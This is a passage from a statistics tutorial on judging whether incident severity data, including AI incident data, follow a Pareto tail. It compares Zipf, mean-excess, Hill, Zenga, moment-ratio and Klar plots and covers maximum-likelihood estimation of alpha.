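The shift brings the vertical spacing of the largest values closer to what a Pareto law predicts. In a Pareto sample, the logarithms of the largest and second-largest values differ by 1 / alpha on average, so on a line of slope −alpha their heights should differ by about 1. Plain ranks put them ln 2 − ln 1 = 0.69 apart, which makes the line too shallow, while shifted ranks put them ln 1.5 − ln 0.5 = 1.10 apart. The heights of the second and third values should differ by about 0.5, and they differ by 0.41 with plain ranks and 0.51 with shifted ranks.

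Gabaix and Ibragimov tested the correction on exact Pareto data with an alpha of 1, fitting 50 points at a time:

| | Average estimate | Reported standard error | Actual standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rank | 0.924 | 0.024 | 0.185 |
| Rank − 1/2 | 1.011 | 0.202 | 0.199 |

The plain method had a modest bias, but its reported error was almost eight times too small. Santos and Cajueiro point out that the shift reduces the bias without removing it, and they derive an exact correction.

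A correctly calculated standard error often shows that the alpha estimated from a Zipf plot is too uncertain to support strong conclusions. For the 135 largest American metropolitan areas in 1991, Gabaix and Ibragimov estimated an alpha of 1.05 with a standard error of 0.128. The 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 1.3, so the mean could be finite or infinite. If the line were fitted to 20 AI incidents, the standard error would be almost a third of the estimate.

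The correction doesn't help if the line is fitted to the wrong part of the distribution. Gabaix and Ibragimov also drew samples of 2,000 values from a Student t distribution, which is bell-shaped with power-law tails. The true tail index was 4. When they fitted the line to the largest 50 values, the corrected estimate averaged 3.44. When they used the largest 500, it averaged 2.05, with a standard error of only 0.13.

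The formula also assumes that observations are independent. When each value in a simulated series carried over 80% of the previous one, the actual standard deviation with 50 points was 0.56, while the formula gave 0.30. Incidents that share a cause, such as a fault in one widely used model, could create a similar problem.

The correction's main limitation is that it assumes a Pareto tail without testing for one. It would give an alpha of about 2, with a standard error of about 0.26, for the 122 lognormal values above 2, even though a lognormal has no tail index.

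### Choosing where the line starts

Most Zipf plots curve at the left and look straighter further right, so the analyst has to decide where the line begins. Clauset and colleagues note that people commonly pick the point where the plot starts to look straight, and they object that this is subjective and sensitive to noise. It also uses the same data to choose the starting point and to judge whether the rest is straight. Because the analyst has already discarded the curved part, the straightness of the rest is mostly a result of the selection, and neither R-squared nor the corrected standard error accounts for how the starting point was chosen.

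The choice of where to start the line can change alpha substantially. For the lognormal with a sigma of 1, lines starting at 1, 2 and 5 have slopes of about −1.6, −2.0 and −2.7 in a large sample. This drift is a warning that the tail may not be Pareto, because a Pareto tail's slope should settle once the start passes the threshold. But in a sample of 500, the line starting at 5 would be fitted to about 27 points and have a standard error of about 0.7, so the analyst could easily attribute the drift to chance.

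Santos and Cajueiro found both patterns in real data. As they raised the starting point, alpha kept rising for American cities but leveled off near 3 for daily movements in the S&P 500.

Hu fixes the start of the line in advance at the 90th percentile rather than choosing it by eye. That point could still be too low or too high, but the analyst can't adjust it to make the plot look better. Anyone who chooses by eye should at least report the slope for several starting points.

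### What curvature can rule out

A straight line is necessary for a Pareto tail, so clear curvature is evidence against one. How strong that evidence is depends on where the curvature occurs. A bend at the left may only mean that the Pareto tail starts at a higher severity, or that small incidents are missing from the record. A bend in the last few points may be due to chance or to a limit on how large a loss can be. Curvature in the middle, where each stretch of the line contains many incidents, is much harder to reconcile with a Pareto tail.

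A simple check is to compute the fraction of incidents above x that also exceed 2x. Under a Pareto tail, this fraction is the same for every x above the threshold. Under the lognormal with a sigma of 1, it falls from 34% at x = 2 to 20% at x = 5. With 10,000 incidents, about 540 would exceed 5, and chance could not plausibly explain the drop. With 500 incidents, only about 27 would exceed 5, and the drop would be inconclusive, at about one and a half times its standard error.

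## Drawing and reading a mean-excess plot

A mean-excess plot is the second quick check for a Pareto tail, and it uses linear axes. It can distinguish heavy tails from exponential ones, but it is worse than a Zipf plot at distinguishing a Pareto from a lognormal.

### Constructing the plot

The mean excess at a threshold u is the average amount by which severities above u exceed u:

e(u) = E[X − u | X > u]

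To estimate the mean excess, the analyst adds up the excesses of the incidents above u and divides by the number of those incidents. The plot repeats this calculation with every observed severity except the largest as the threshold. In the earlier example of ten losses, three exceed $5 million ($8 million, $12 million and $30 million). Their excesses are $3 million, $7 million and $25 million, so the mean excess is $11.7 million.

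| Threshold ($ million) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses above it | 9 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean excess ($ million) | 6.7 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 11.7 | 13.0 | 18.0 |

The points rise steadily, which suggests a heavy tail, but the rise depends on a single loss. If the largest loss were $15 million instead of $30 million, the mean excesses would be 5.0, 6.0, 6.0, 6.7, 5.5 and 3.0.

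### The shapes for a Pareto and its rivals

The mean excess equals the area under the survival function beyond u, divided by S(u). In a Pareto tail, S(x) / S(u) = (u / x)^alpha, so

e(u) = ∫ (u / x)^alpha dx, from x = u to infinity, = u / (alpha − 1)

The integral is finite only if alpha is above 1, in which case plotting the mean excess against the threshold gives a straight line with slope 1 / (alpha − 1). If alpha is 1.5, the slope is 2, so losses above $1 million exceed that threshold by $2 million on average, and losses above $10 million exceed theirs by $20 million. The slope is 0.5 when alpha is 3 and 10 when alpha is 1.1.

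For a generalized Pareto distribution (GPD), raising the threshold by y gives a mean excess of

(beta + xi × y) / (1 − xi)

This is a line with slope xi / (1 − xi), provided xi is below 1. The slope has the same sign as xi, so the line rises for a power-law tail, is flat for an exponential and falls for a distribution with a largest possible value. Ghosh and Resnick note that only the GPD has an exactly linear mean excess, and credit Davison and Smith with turning this property into a graphical check in 1990. A measured slope of b gives xi = b / (1 + b), or alpha = 1 + 1 / b.

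A pure Pareto line, extended to the left, passes through the origin, while a GPD line can cross the vertical axis anywhere above the origin. If severities above some level follow a pure Pareto law, the mean excess divided by the threshold should therefore be the same at every threshold above that level.

For very large u, the lognormal's mean excess is close to sigma² × u / (ln u − mu), which keeps rising but with a gradually decreasing slope. Distinguishing a lognormal from a Pareto on the plot therefore depends on detecting this curvature, because the Pareto's mean excess rises in a straight line.

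### Confusing the mean excess with the mean above the threshold

The average severity of incidents above u is e(u) + u, which is easy to plot by mistake instead of e(u). *Are your data really Pareto distributed?* confuses the two in its text, though its later formulas are right. It cites van der Wijk's law, under which the average income of people above any level is proportional to that level, and then treats that average as the mean excess.

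Plotting the average of the values above u, instead of their mean excess over u, adds 1 to the slope. A Pareto tail with an alpha of 1.5 would then have a slope of 3 instead of 2, and the conversion formula would give an alpha of 1.33. The error is more serious for thin tails. An exponential has a flat mean excess, but its average above u rises with a slope of 1, so an analyst who plotted that average would report a Pareto tail with an alpha of 2.

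### How well the slope recovers the tail

Ghosh and Resnick proved that if xi is between 0 and 1, the points for the k largest observations converge to a fixed line with slope xi / (1 − xi) as the sample grows. The result requires k to grow too, but to become a smaller and smaller share of the data. It also requires dividing both coordinates by the kth largest observation, which changes the labels on the axes but not the plot's shape.

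The proof doesn't establish how large a sample has to be, so they also simulated data and fitted least-squares lines:

| Simulated data | Sample size | True xi | Fitted slope | Xi implied by the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPD, alpha of 2 | 50,000 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| Stable distribution, alpha of 1.5 | 50,000 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.64 |
| Power law with a logarithmic factor, alpha of 2 | 100,000 | 0.50 | 1.79 | 0.64 |
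| Lognormal, sigma of 1 | 100,000 | 0 | 0.34 to 0.27 | 0.25 to 0.21 |

The first two estimates are good. The stable distribution has a Pareto tail but a different shape at lower values, and the plot became straighter as Ghosh and Resnick restricted it to higher thresholds. The third tail is a power law multiplied by a factor that changes very slowly. Its slope implies an alpha of about 1.6, well below the true value of 2, even with a sample of 100,000. The lognormal estimates fell as the threshold rose, but even the lowest was far from zero.

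Their three real datasets gave mixed results. For the sizes of large Internet responses recorded at the University of North Carolina in April 2000, the plot was very straight and gave a xi of 0.59, close to the 0.64 from another graphical method. For daily water flow in the Hudson River, after they removed seasonal patterns and day-to-day dependence, the mean-excess plot gave a xi of 0.26 (an alpha of 3.8), but they preferred the value of about 0.4 (an alpha of 2.5) suggested by two other methods. For ozone levels in New York City, similarly adjusted, the line was almost flat and xi was 0.05, which is close to an exponential tail.

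### The last points

The right-hand end of a mean-excess plot is even less reliable than that of a Zipf plot. Each of the last few points is an average of very few excesses, and the final point is the gap between the two largest observations. For a Pareto distribution with an alpha of 1.5, the true line has a slope of 2, yet the final point is lower than the one before it in about 39% of samples.

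Because the axes are linear, these points also take up most of the plot's width. In the earlier lognormal example, only about five of the 500 values exceed 10. If the plot starts at 2 and the largest value is 30, the range from 10 to 30 takes up about 70% of the width.

The usual remedy is to leave out the last points. *Are your data really Pareto distributed?* describes a habit of ignoring the 5 to 10 highest thresholds, and *graph mrlplot*, a plotting function for the statistical language R, stops by default just below the fifth-largest observation. Ghosh and Resnick left out the top 250 of 50,000 points in one plot. They point out that the analyst must then choose two cutoffs, one at each end, whereas most other tail plots need only one. The extra choice makes it easier to find a stretch that looks straight.

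The largest losses still affect the plot after its last points are omitted, because they stay in the average at every lower threshold. In the ten-loss example, the $30 million loss supplies $25 million of the $35 million total excess above $5 million. Correcting that loss to $60 million would raise every point on the plot. Neighboring points therefore tend to be too high or too low together, as on a Zipf plot, and a smooth rise may reflect only one very large loss in the sample.

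### Confidence intervals and bands

The simplest way to estimate the uncertainty of each point is to treat it as an ordinary average. *Estimation of Mean Residual Life* (2017), whose title uses another name for the mean excess, gives the standard error as the standard deviation of the observations above the threshold divided by the square root of their number. Plotting software generally does the same. R Documentation's *mrlplot* describes intervals that assume sample means are approximately normal, and a similar tool, documented in *mrlplot function*, omits the interval when fewer than five observations exceed the threshold.

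These intervals require a finite variance, so they are invalid when alpha is 2 or less. Klar (2023), in *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions*, gives the example of 2,167 large Danish fire insurance claims, whose mean-excess plot rises and is reasonably straight. Earlier analyses put alpha below 2 for these claims, so the intervals don't apply. When alpha is between 1 and 2, most samples also underestimate the mean excess because they lack the rare large losses that raise the average to its true value.

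Das and Ghosh (2010) developed bands that cover a whole stretch of the plot in *Weak limits for exploratory plots in the analysis of extremes*. The analyst chooses the k largest observations, leaves out the most extreme of the corresponding points, and estimates xi by some other method. The analyst then simulates how far a plot with that xi typically deviates from its line, and widens the observed plot by that distance to form a band. If the line with slope xi / (1 − xi) stays inside the band, the data are consistent with a power-law tail.

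They tested this on 50,000 values from a Pareto distribution with an alpha of 4, using the largest 2,000 to 3,000 values and leaving out the top 7.5% or 10% of those. The true line stayed inside the bands. They remark that the plot was so erratic at the upper end that, without the bands, it would have been hard to believe the data had such a tail. When alpha is above 2, the width of the bands is inversely proportional to the square root of k. An analyst with 100 incidents above the threshold would therefore get bands about 4.5 times as wide as with 2,000.

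Heavier tails give wider bands. When alpha is between 1 and 2, the width depends on the largest observation. In a sample of 50,000 with alpha 1.5, Das and Ghosh found the 99% band too wide to be very useful. They have no result for alpha exactly 2, and they consider bands meaningless when alpha is 1 or less.

Das and Ghosh (2015), in *Detecting tail behavior*, extended the method to tails with a xi of zero or less. The bands for a xi of zero contained the correct flat line for 10,000 exponential values but missed it for 10,000 lognormal values, even though the lognormal's xi is also zero in the limit. For daily peak flows of the river Aare in Switzerland, the bands excluded a flat line but were consistent with a xi of 0.16, and Das and Ghosh concluded that the flows were perhaps slightly heavy-tailed. That conclusion seems fair if "heavy-tailed" only means heavier than exponential. It wouldn't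 support a power law, since the lognormal sample also failed the flat-line test.

### A lognormal sample that passes both checks

*Are your data really Pareto distributed?* uses an experiment to show how easily the two plots can mislead together. It presents a Zipf plot and a mean-excess plot of 500 observations without identifying their source. The Zipf plot curves at the left but looks straight for values above 2. The mean-excess plot falls slightly, levels off, and then clearly rises at thresholds above 2. When redrawn with only the 118 observations above 2, both plots look as they should for a Pareto sample, apart from some scatter at the highest thresholds. An analyst would probably conclude that nearly a quarter of the data belong to a Pareto tail.

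The data actually came from a lognormal with mu = 0 and sigma = 1. The paper uses a sigma of 1 to avoid the objection that the difference hardly matters. That objection might hold for a lognormal with a very large sigma, whose tail is so heavy that either model would do, but the tail here is much lighter.

The exact mean excess of this lognormal explains why the plot looks straight:

| Threshold | Mean excess | Average slope since the previous threshold | Expected number above it, of 500 | Standard error of the mean excess |
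|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.2 | | 122 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 0.37 | 27 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 0.32 | 5 | 2.8 |

The slope falls only from 0.37 to 0.32. If it stayed at 0.37 beyond a threshold of 5, the curve would reach 5.2 at a threshold of 10 instead of 4.9. That gap of 0.3 is about a tenth of the standard error at 10, so no one could see it in a sample of this size.

The paper estimates from simulations that it takes more than 10,000 observations, on average, to distinguish the two mean-excess curves clearly. Even that may be too few, because with 10,000 observations the standard error at a threshold of 10 is still about 0.6, twice the gap between the curves. With 100,000 it is about 0.2. Ghosh and Resnick had a sample of that size from the same lognormal and could see the curve only after a detailed analysis. They add that they knew what to look for, and that doing the same with real data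 would be extremely difficult. A Zipf plot of 10,000 such values already bends visibly, so the mean-excess plot adds little for this purpose.

The range of the data is consistent with a Pareto, although the paper also argues that values between 2 and 30 are too close together and should have raised suspicion. The Zipf plot suggests an alpha of about 2. With that alpha, the largest of 118 Pareto values above 2 has a median of 26, so a maximum near 30 is about what an analyst should expect.

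Comparing the two plots numerically is more informative. The mean-excess plot's slope of 0.37 implies an alpha of 3.7, while the Zipf plot gives about 2. The ratio of mean excess to threshold, which should be constant for a pure Pareto, falls from 1.1 at a threshold of 2 to 0.5 at a threshold of 10. So above 2, the lognormal looks like a GPD but not much like a pure Pareto. But in a sample of 500, the slope of the mean-excess plot is so uncertain that an analyst could attribute the disagreement between the plots to chance. The disagreement would still be a reason to doubt the Pareto model and collect more data.

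### When the mean is infinite

If alpha is 1 or less, the true mean excess is infinite at every threshold. The sample mean excess is still finite because it is an average of finitely many losses, so software will draw the plot without warning.

Ghosh and Resnick proved that when xi is above 1, the plot converges to a random curve instead of a fixed line, even with the two axes rescaled separately. The plot's height depends on the few largest losses, so two equally large samples from the same distribution can produce very different plots. The limit is also random when xi is exactly 1. Ghosh and Resnick conclude that an analyst needs to know the mean is finite before using the plot, and Chen and Wang likewise state that the plot doesn't work as a check for infinite-mean models.

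A Pareto tail with an infinite mean also gives the random curve a downward bend, which is supposed to indicate a lognormal. A few enormous losses make up most of the total, so raising the threshold u removes many smaller losses but leaves the total almost unchanged. The mean excess is therefore roughly that total divided by the number of losses remaining. This number falls as u^(−alpha), so the mean excess rises as u^alpha, which bends downward when alpha is below 1. If alpha is 0.5, for example, quadrupling the threshold halves the number of losses and only doubles the mean excess.

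The slope can't reveal the problem either, because the formula b / (1 + b) gives a xi below 1, and therefore a finite mean, for every positive slope b. Ghosh and Resnick simulated 50,000 Pareto values with an alpha of 0.5, which is a xi of 2. Their fitted line had a slope of about 7,781, which gives a xi of 0.9999.

Infinite means are a practical concern for loss data. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025) describes large marine liability claims with estimates of xi from 0.8 to 1.1, which correspond to alphas from 1.25 down to 0.91. The mean-excess plot would be valid only if xi were below 1, because the mean is otherwise infinite.

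An analyst can work around an infinite mean in several ways. Taking the square root of every severity doubles alpha, so a tail with an alpha of 0.7 becomes one with an alpha of 1.4 and a finite mean. Das and Ghosh mention that practitioners sometimes plot the median excess instead. For a Pareto tail, the median excess over a threshold u is u × (2^(1 / alpha) − 1), which is a straight line in u for any alpha. Klar has proposed another plot that doesn't require a finite mean.

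### What the two plots can reject

*Are your data really Pareto distributed?* doesn't recommend abandoning the plots. It argues that a Pareto tail requires both a falling line on the Zipf plot and a rising line on the mean-excess plot, so an analyst who finds either one missing can confidently reject the Pareto hypothesis. On this view, the plots can count against a Pareto tail but can't establish one.

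This seems right for the Zipf plot when many incidents fall in the middle of the tail. The claim needs more qualification for the mean-excess plot, because data that do follow a Pareto law can fail to produce a rising line in several ways.

A small sample can hide the rise in mean excess that a Pareto distribution implies. Suppose 50 incidents come from a Pareto distribution with a threshold of $1 million and an alpha of 3. The true mean excess rises from $0.50 million at the threshold to $0.86 million at the severity that a fifth of incidents exceed. But only about ten incidents lie above that severity, so the standard error of the estimate there is about $0.47 million, which is larger than the rise. A flat or falling plot would therefore be unsurprising and wouldn't justify rejecting the Pareto.

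A limit on recorded losses can also bend the line. If losses have a Pareto tail with an alpha of 1.5, the mean excess over a threshold u is 2u. If an insurer records every loss above the policy limit H as H, the mean excess becomes 2u × (1 − √(u / H)). This is 32% too low when u is a tenth of H. It peaks when u is 44% of H, then falls to zero at H. The recorded amounts no longer follow a Pareto law near H, but the underlying losses still do. An analyst studying the underlying losses would have to find out which records are at the limit.

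The most serious difficulty arises when the mean is infinite, because the plot then curves in a way that an analyst would normally take as evidence for a lognormal. An analyst who rejected the Pareto for this reason would replace a very heavy tail with a much lighter one, and anyone using the result would underestimate the largest losses.

The analyst should therefore estimate alpha from the Zipf plot first, and rely on the mean-excess plot only if the uncertainty interval for alpha lies above 1. With Gabaix and Ibragimov's standard error, the 95% interval lies above 1 only if the estimate is above about 1.4 with 100 incidents above the threshold, or about 2.6 with 20.

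## Adding plots that fail in different ways

A sample of 500 lognormal values can look Pareto on both a Zipf plot and a mean-excess plot. *Are your data really Pareto distributed?* therefore adds a moment-ratio plot and a Zenga plot, and other authors have proposed several more. An extra plot helps only if it fails under different conditions from the first two.

### The moment-ratio plot

This plot reduces a sample to a single point. The horizontal coordinate is the coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The vertical coordinate is the skewness, which is the average cubed deviation from the mean divided by the cube of the standard deviation. The analyst compares the point with curves for known distributions. For a lognormal, with w = exp(sigma²),

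CV = √(w − 1), skewness = (w + 2) × √(w − 1)

For a Pareto with alpha above 3,

CV = 1 / √(alpha × (alpha − 2)), skewness = 2 × (alpha + 1) / (alpha − 3) × √(1 − 2 / alpha)

A Pareto with an alpha of 4 has a CV of 0.35 and a skewness of 7.1, while a lognormal with the same CV has a skewness of 1.1. The 2013 paper divides by the last square root instead of multiplying by it, in both its text and its code, which doubles the Pareto skewness at this alpha to 14.1. The code needs correcting before reuse.

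The paper's lognormal sample of 500 fell close to the lognormal curve. The paper reports error rates of about 4% with 1,000 observations and 1% with more than 5,000, but it doesn't list the values of alpha and sigma used in the simulations. It also gives a rule of thumb: if the CV is below 2, a skewness above 14 suggests a Pareto.

Small samples can't satisfy that rule. Skewness is greatest when one value is large and all the others are equal, which gives (n − 2) / √(n − 1), or roughly the square root of n. With fewer than about 200 incidents, skewness can't reach 14. With 500, a single loss would have to supply roughly 70% of the total squared deviation to reach it. Cox (2010) remarks in *Speaking Stata* that people keep rediscovering such limits, which remain poorly known, and that in extreme cases no sample can match the skewness of the distribution it came from. For example, a lognormal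 with a sigma of 1 has a skewness of 6.2, which no sample of 40 can reach.

Heavy tails cause a worse problem. The true skewness is infinite when alpha is 3 or less, and the true CV is infinite when alpha is 2 or less, so the plotted point does not converge as the sample grows. For example, 500 values at evenly spaced probabilities from a Pareto with an alpha of 1.5 have a CV of 2.0 and a skewness of 11.7. That is below the lognormal curve (14.4 at that CV), so a reader of the plot would classify them as lognormal. With 5,000 values, the CV is 3.1 and the skewness is 32, still below the curve's 39.

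If one loss makes up more than about half of the total, the point falls even lower, into a zone that the paper treats as ruling out both the Pareto and the lognormal, because the skewness has reached its ceiling while the CV can still grow. The skewness also has a lower limit. *Bounded distributions place limits on skewness and larger moments* (2023) shows that the skewness of a positive quantity must exceed CV − 1 / CV. When a sample's CV is very large, its skewness is therefore confined to a narrow range, whatever the distribution. The moment-ratio plot seems worth using only when other estimates of alpha are above about 2.5, the value in the paper's own Pareto example.

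### The Zenga plot

The Zenga plot splits the sorted incidents at a fraction u and compares the average severity of the two groups:

Z(u) = 1 − (average of the lowest fraction u) / (average of the rest)

If Z(0.9) is 0.76, an average incident in the bottom 90% is 24% as severe as an average incident in the top 10%.

The paper states that this curve is constant at 1 − exp(−sigma²) for a lognormal and equals 1 − (1 − u)^(1 / (alpha × (alpha − 1))) for a Pareto. Neither formula follows from the curve's definition. Both match an older curve that Zenga proposed in 1984, which compares the severity below which a fraction u of incidents fall with the severity below which the same fraction of total harm falls.

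The correct Pareto formula takes two steps. The lowest fraction u of incidents account for a share L(u) = 1 − (1 − u)^(1 − 1 / alpha) of the harm. Substituting this into Z(u) = (u − L(u)) / (u × (1 − L(u))), which is the definition rewritten, gives

Z(u) = (1 − (1 − u)^(1 / alpha)) / u

This curve rises from 1 / alpha to 1. The lognormal curve is U-shaped:

| Fraction u | Pareto, alpha of 2 | Lognormal, sigma of 1 | Same lognormal, values above 2 only |
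|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The paper describes the curve for its lognormal sample as roughly constant at 0.63, but under the paper's own definition the true curve never falls below 0.80. Requiring a flat line before accepting a lognormal would be the wrong test.

The last column shows a more basic limitation. The full lognormal looks different from the Pareto mainly because it includes many incidents close to zero. Above a threshold of 2, the lognormal's curve rises much like the Pareto's. A sample of 500 has only about 12 values in the top tenth of that tail, too few to reliably distinguish 0.70 from 0.76.

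The Zenga plot also repeats information from the mean-excess plot. *Some More Properties of the Unit-Gompertz Distribution* (2020) gives a formula that, at a severity x, depends only on the mean, the share of incidents below x and the mean excess e(x):

Z = (1 − mean / (x + e(x))) / (share below x)

Like the mean-excess plot, it requires a finite mean, so alpha must be above 1.

### The maximum-to-sum plot

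The maximum-to-sum plot checks whether a moment is finite. The analyst raises each severity to a power p, divides the largest of the first n results by their sum, and plots this ratio against n. Setting p to 1 checks whether the mean is finite, and setting it to 2 checks the variance. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives the underlying theorem that the ratio goes to zero as n grows if incidents are independent draws from one distribution and the mean of severity raised to the power p is finite.

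A max-to-sum plot raises each value to the power p and tracks the ratio of the largest result to the sum as the sample grows. For a Pareto, the ratio goes to zero when p is below alpha and keeps jumping when p is alpha or more. For a lognormal, it goes to zero for every p, but sometimes very slowly. With a sigma of 1 and p = 4, the ratio is typically almost one half at n = 500 and still about 30% at n = 5,000. Someone looking at that plot could easily conclude that the fourth moment is infinite, although it is finite.

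The plot is also a weak check on whether the mean is finite when alpha is near 1. As the number of incidents grows from 500 to 5,000, the typical ratio for p = 1 falls from about 0.15 to 0.10 if alpha is 1.1, and from about 0.26 to 0.22 if alpha is 0.9. The ratio varies between individual samples by far more than these differences.

The order of the incidents matters too. In *Fat-Tailed Distributions*, Cooke, Nieboer and Misiewicz (2011) plotted running averages of American disaster damage, which could have been rising because of a trend or because the mean was infinite. So they redrew the averages with the same losses in three random orders. Shuffling the AI incidents several times is a sensible precaution too.

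### The Hill plot

The Hill estimate of xi is the average logarithm of the ratio of each of the k largest losses to the (k+1)th largest. A Hill plot shows this estimate, or its reciprocal, alpha, for every k. For a pure Pareto, the plot is flat apart from noise, while for a lognormal, alpha rises as k shrinks. In a large lognormal sample with a sigma of 1, alpha is about 2.1 for the top 10% of values, 2.9 for the top 1% and 3.6 for the top 0.1%.

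The estimate is positive whatever the distribution, so it can't show that xi is zero. Rácz, Ruppert and Filip (2020), in *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes*, suggest considering other models when the estimate is below 0.3. This cutoff is reasonable but would miss many lognormals. They simulated lognormal samples of 10,000 with a sigma of 2.8, and the top 100 values in such a sample give an estimate of about 0.95 on average.

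Reading the plot is hard even when the tail is a power law. The usual advice is to look for a stable stretch of the line. *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) calls this "notoriously difficult" because the line behaves much like a random walk. Neighboring estimates share most of their data, so a flat stretch can easily arise by chance. For a Pareto, the estimates from the top 50 and top 60 losses have a correlation of 0.91. Belzile and Davison recommend plotting against the logarithm of k and require at least about 20 exceedances. *Scale-free Networks Well Done* (2018) mentions the nickname "Hill Horror Plots" and describes a smoothed version that averages neighboring estimates, which makes the line easier to read but adds no information.

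A Hill plot can also be stable over a range where its estimates are wrong. *Threshold selection and trimming in extremes* (2019) shows a Hill plot for a log-gamma distribution, which is a power law with a logarithmic factor. The plot is stable up to about the 500 largest values but badly biased throughout. Cooke and colleagues compared samples from a Pareto and a Burr distribution, both with an alpha of 1. The Hill plot recovered alpha well for the Pareto but gave no clear value for the Burr, whose tail only gradually approaches a power law.

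### Klar's tail plot

Klar avoids the need for a finite mean by comparing losses in pairs. For every pair of losses at or above a threshold u, the analyst divides their difference by their sum, then averages the results to get t(u). Each ratio lies between 0 and 1, so the average always exists. In the earlier example of ten losses, the losses of at least $8 million are 8, 12 and 30. The three ratios are 4/20, 22/38 and 18/42, which average 0.40.

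Raising the threshold of a Pareto tail only rescales the losses above it, and the rescaling cancels in each ratio. Klar proves that t(u) is constant for a Pareto and for no other continuous distribution with a smallest value. The height of the line gives alpha:

| Alpha | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t(u) | 0.571 | 0.386 | 0.227 | 0.159 |

Klar's text gives the value for an alpha of 1 as 0.368, but its formula, 2 ln 2 − 1, equals 0.386. The difference matters because this value separates finite from infinite means.

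For a lognormal, t(u) falls toward zero. With a sigma of 1, it drops from about 0.24 at a threshold of 2 to about 0.16 at 10. But a sample of 500 has very few values that large, so this plot, like the Zipf plot, is unreliable at high thresholds. Rounding can also distort it, because two losses recorded as the same amount contribute a zero.

Klar's examples show how the plot can help judge whether a very heavy tail has a finite mean. For 6,599 wildfire suppression costs in Alberta, alpha was 0.82 for the largest 2,197 costs, 0.94 for the largest 293 and 1.17 for the largest 142. The lower thresholds suggested an infinite mean, but Klar favored a finite mean because the line became stable at the higher thresholds. For 125 nuclear accidents costing over $10 million, the line never became stable, though alpha stayed between 0.40 and 0.78. Klar considered a Pareto possible and an infinite mean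 very likely.

The plot can also lead to a different conclusion from formal tests. Earlier researchers tested 40 wind-catastrophe losses and found no evidence against a Pareto distribution. In Klar's plot, alpha rose from 0.79 for all 40 losses to 2.89 for the largest 10, and Klar concluded that the plot was clear evidence against the Pareto model. That conclusion seems a little strong for a change that depends on ten losses. In Klar's simulations with an alpha of 1, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 91% of the time when about 20 losses lay above the threshold, and close to 95% of the time when about 160 did.

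### Which plots to draw for 50, 500 and 5,000 incidents

With 50 usable severities, it seems best to draw a Zipf plot and Klar's plot, both with intervals. Keeping at least 20 exceedances prevents the threshold from going much above the median, so the analyst can hardly check whether the estimate of alpha stabilizes as the threshold rises. The sample skewness of 50 values can't exceed about 7, and a Hill plot would mostly show noise. These data might rule out an exponential tail, but they are very unlikely to distinguish a Pareto from a lognormal.

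With 500 observations, a Hill plot against the logarithm of k becomes useful, mainly for showing whether alpha drifts as the threshold rises. A mean-excess plot is worth adding if the interval for alpha lies above 1. If it doesn't, a shuffled maximum-to-sum plot can show how much a single incident dominates the total. The Zenga plot can be left out because it would mostly repeat the mean-excess plot.

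With 5,000 values, the Zipf plot alone can provide much of the evidence for telling a lognormal from a Pareto law. For the lognormal with a sigma of 1, about 270 values lie above 5, and in the earlier check, the share of values above x that also exceed 2x would drop by roughly six standard errors between x = 2 and x = 5. The moment-ratio plot is also worth drawing at this sample size if alpha appears to be above 2.5.

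A sample of 5,000 also allows an aggregation check, in which the analyst sums the losses in random groups of ten and redraws the mean-excess plot. Cooke and colleagues found that the plot kept its shape for a Pareto with an alpha of 1 but collapsed for an exponential. With 5,000 values and larger groups, it also collapsed for a Pareto with an alpha of 2, much as it did for a stretched exponential, whose moments are all finite. The check can identify very heavy tails, but it can't establish that they are Pareto.

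### Whether agreement counts as independent evidence

Rácz and colleagues recommend using several tools and checking that they give consistent results. This helps catch mistakes, such as using a mean-excess plot when the mean is infinite. But agreement among five plots of the same losses is much weaker evidence than agreement among five datasets. If the largest loss happens to be unusually large, it makes the tail look heavier on every plot.

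Some of the plots also use nearly the same calculation. The Zenga curve is a function of the mean excess, and Rácz and colleagues note that fitting a properly weighted line to a Zipf plot with its axes swapped gives the Hill estimate. Ghosh and Resnick found that the mean-excess and Hill plots were both misleading for a power law with a logarithmic factor. *Exponentiated Generalized Pareto Distribution* (2017) reports two simulated samples in which a Hill plot and a smoother alternative were both fairly stable but gave the wrong tail index.

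An analyst can check how strongly agreement between the plots supports a Pareto law by fitting a lognormal to the data, simulating a few hundred samples of the same size, and drawing all the plots for each sample. If 30% of these samples look Pareto on every plot, agreement in the real data is weak evidence for a Pareto law. Disagreement between the plots is often more informative, because it can show which assumption has failed.

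Independent evidence has to come from other incidents. An analyst with 5,000 incidents can use half of them to choose the threshold and the plots, then draw those plots for the other half. An analyst with 50 realistically has to wait for more.

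## Fitting the tail and testing it against rivals

With a plot, the analyst has to judge by eye whether the line is straight enough. Clauset and colleagues replaced that judgment with a procedure that later researchers treat as standard. The analyst estimates the threshold and alpha, checks whether samples drawn from the fitted Pareto often fit as badly as the data do, and then compares the Pareto with other tail distributions.

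### Estimating alpha

Suppose the threshold u is known and k incidents lie at or above it. The logarithm of their joint density under a Pareto is k × ln alpha − alpha × Σ ln(x / u), plus terms that don't involve alpha. Maximum likelihood picks the alpha that makes this largest:

alpha = k / Σ ln(x / u)

The reciprocal of this estimate is the Hill estimate of xi. In the earlier example of ten losses, six are at least $3 million (3, 5, 5, 8, 12 and 30). The logarithms of their ratios to $3 million add up to 5.69, so the estimate of alpha is 6 / 5.69, or 1.05.

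The formula above needs a correction for death counts and other whole numbers. When Clauset and colleagues applied it to 10,000 whole numbers generated with a tail index of 1.5 and a threshold of 1, it gave an index of 3.46. Replacing u with u − 1/2 makes the formula accurate to about 1% when the threshold is at least 6. Below that, the exact likelihood for whole numbers is safer, though it has to be maximized numerically. Most fatal AI incidents probably kill one or two people, so death counts would usually need the exact version.

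### Choosing the threshold

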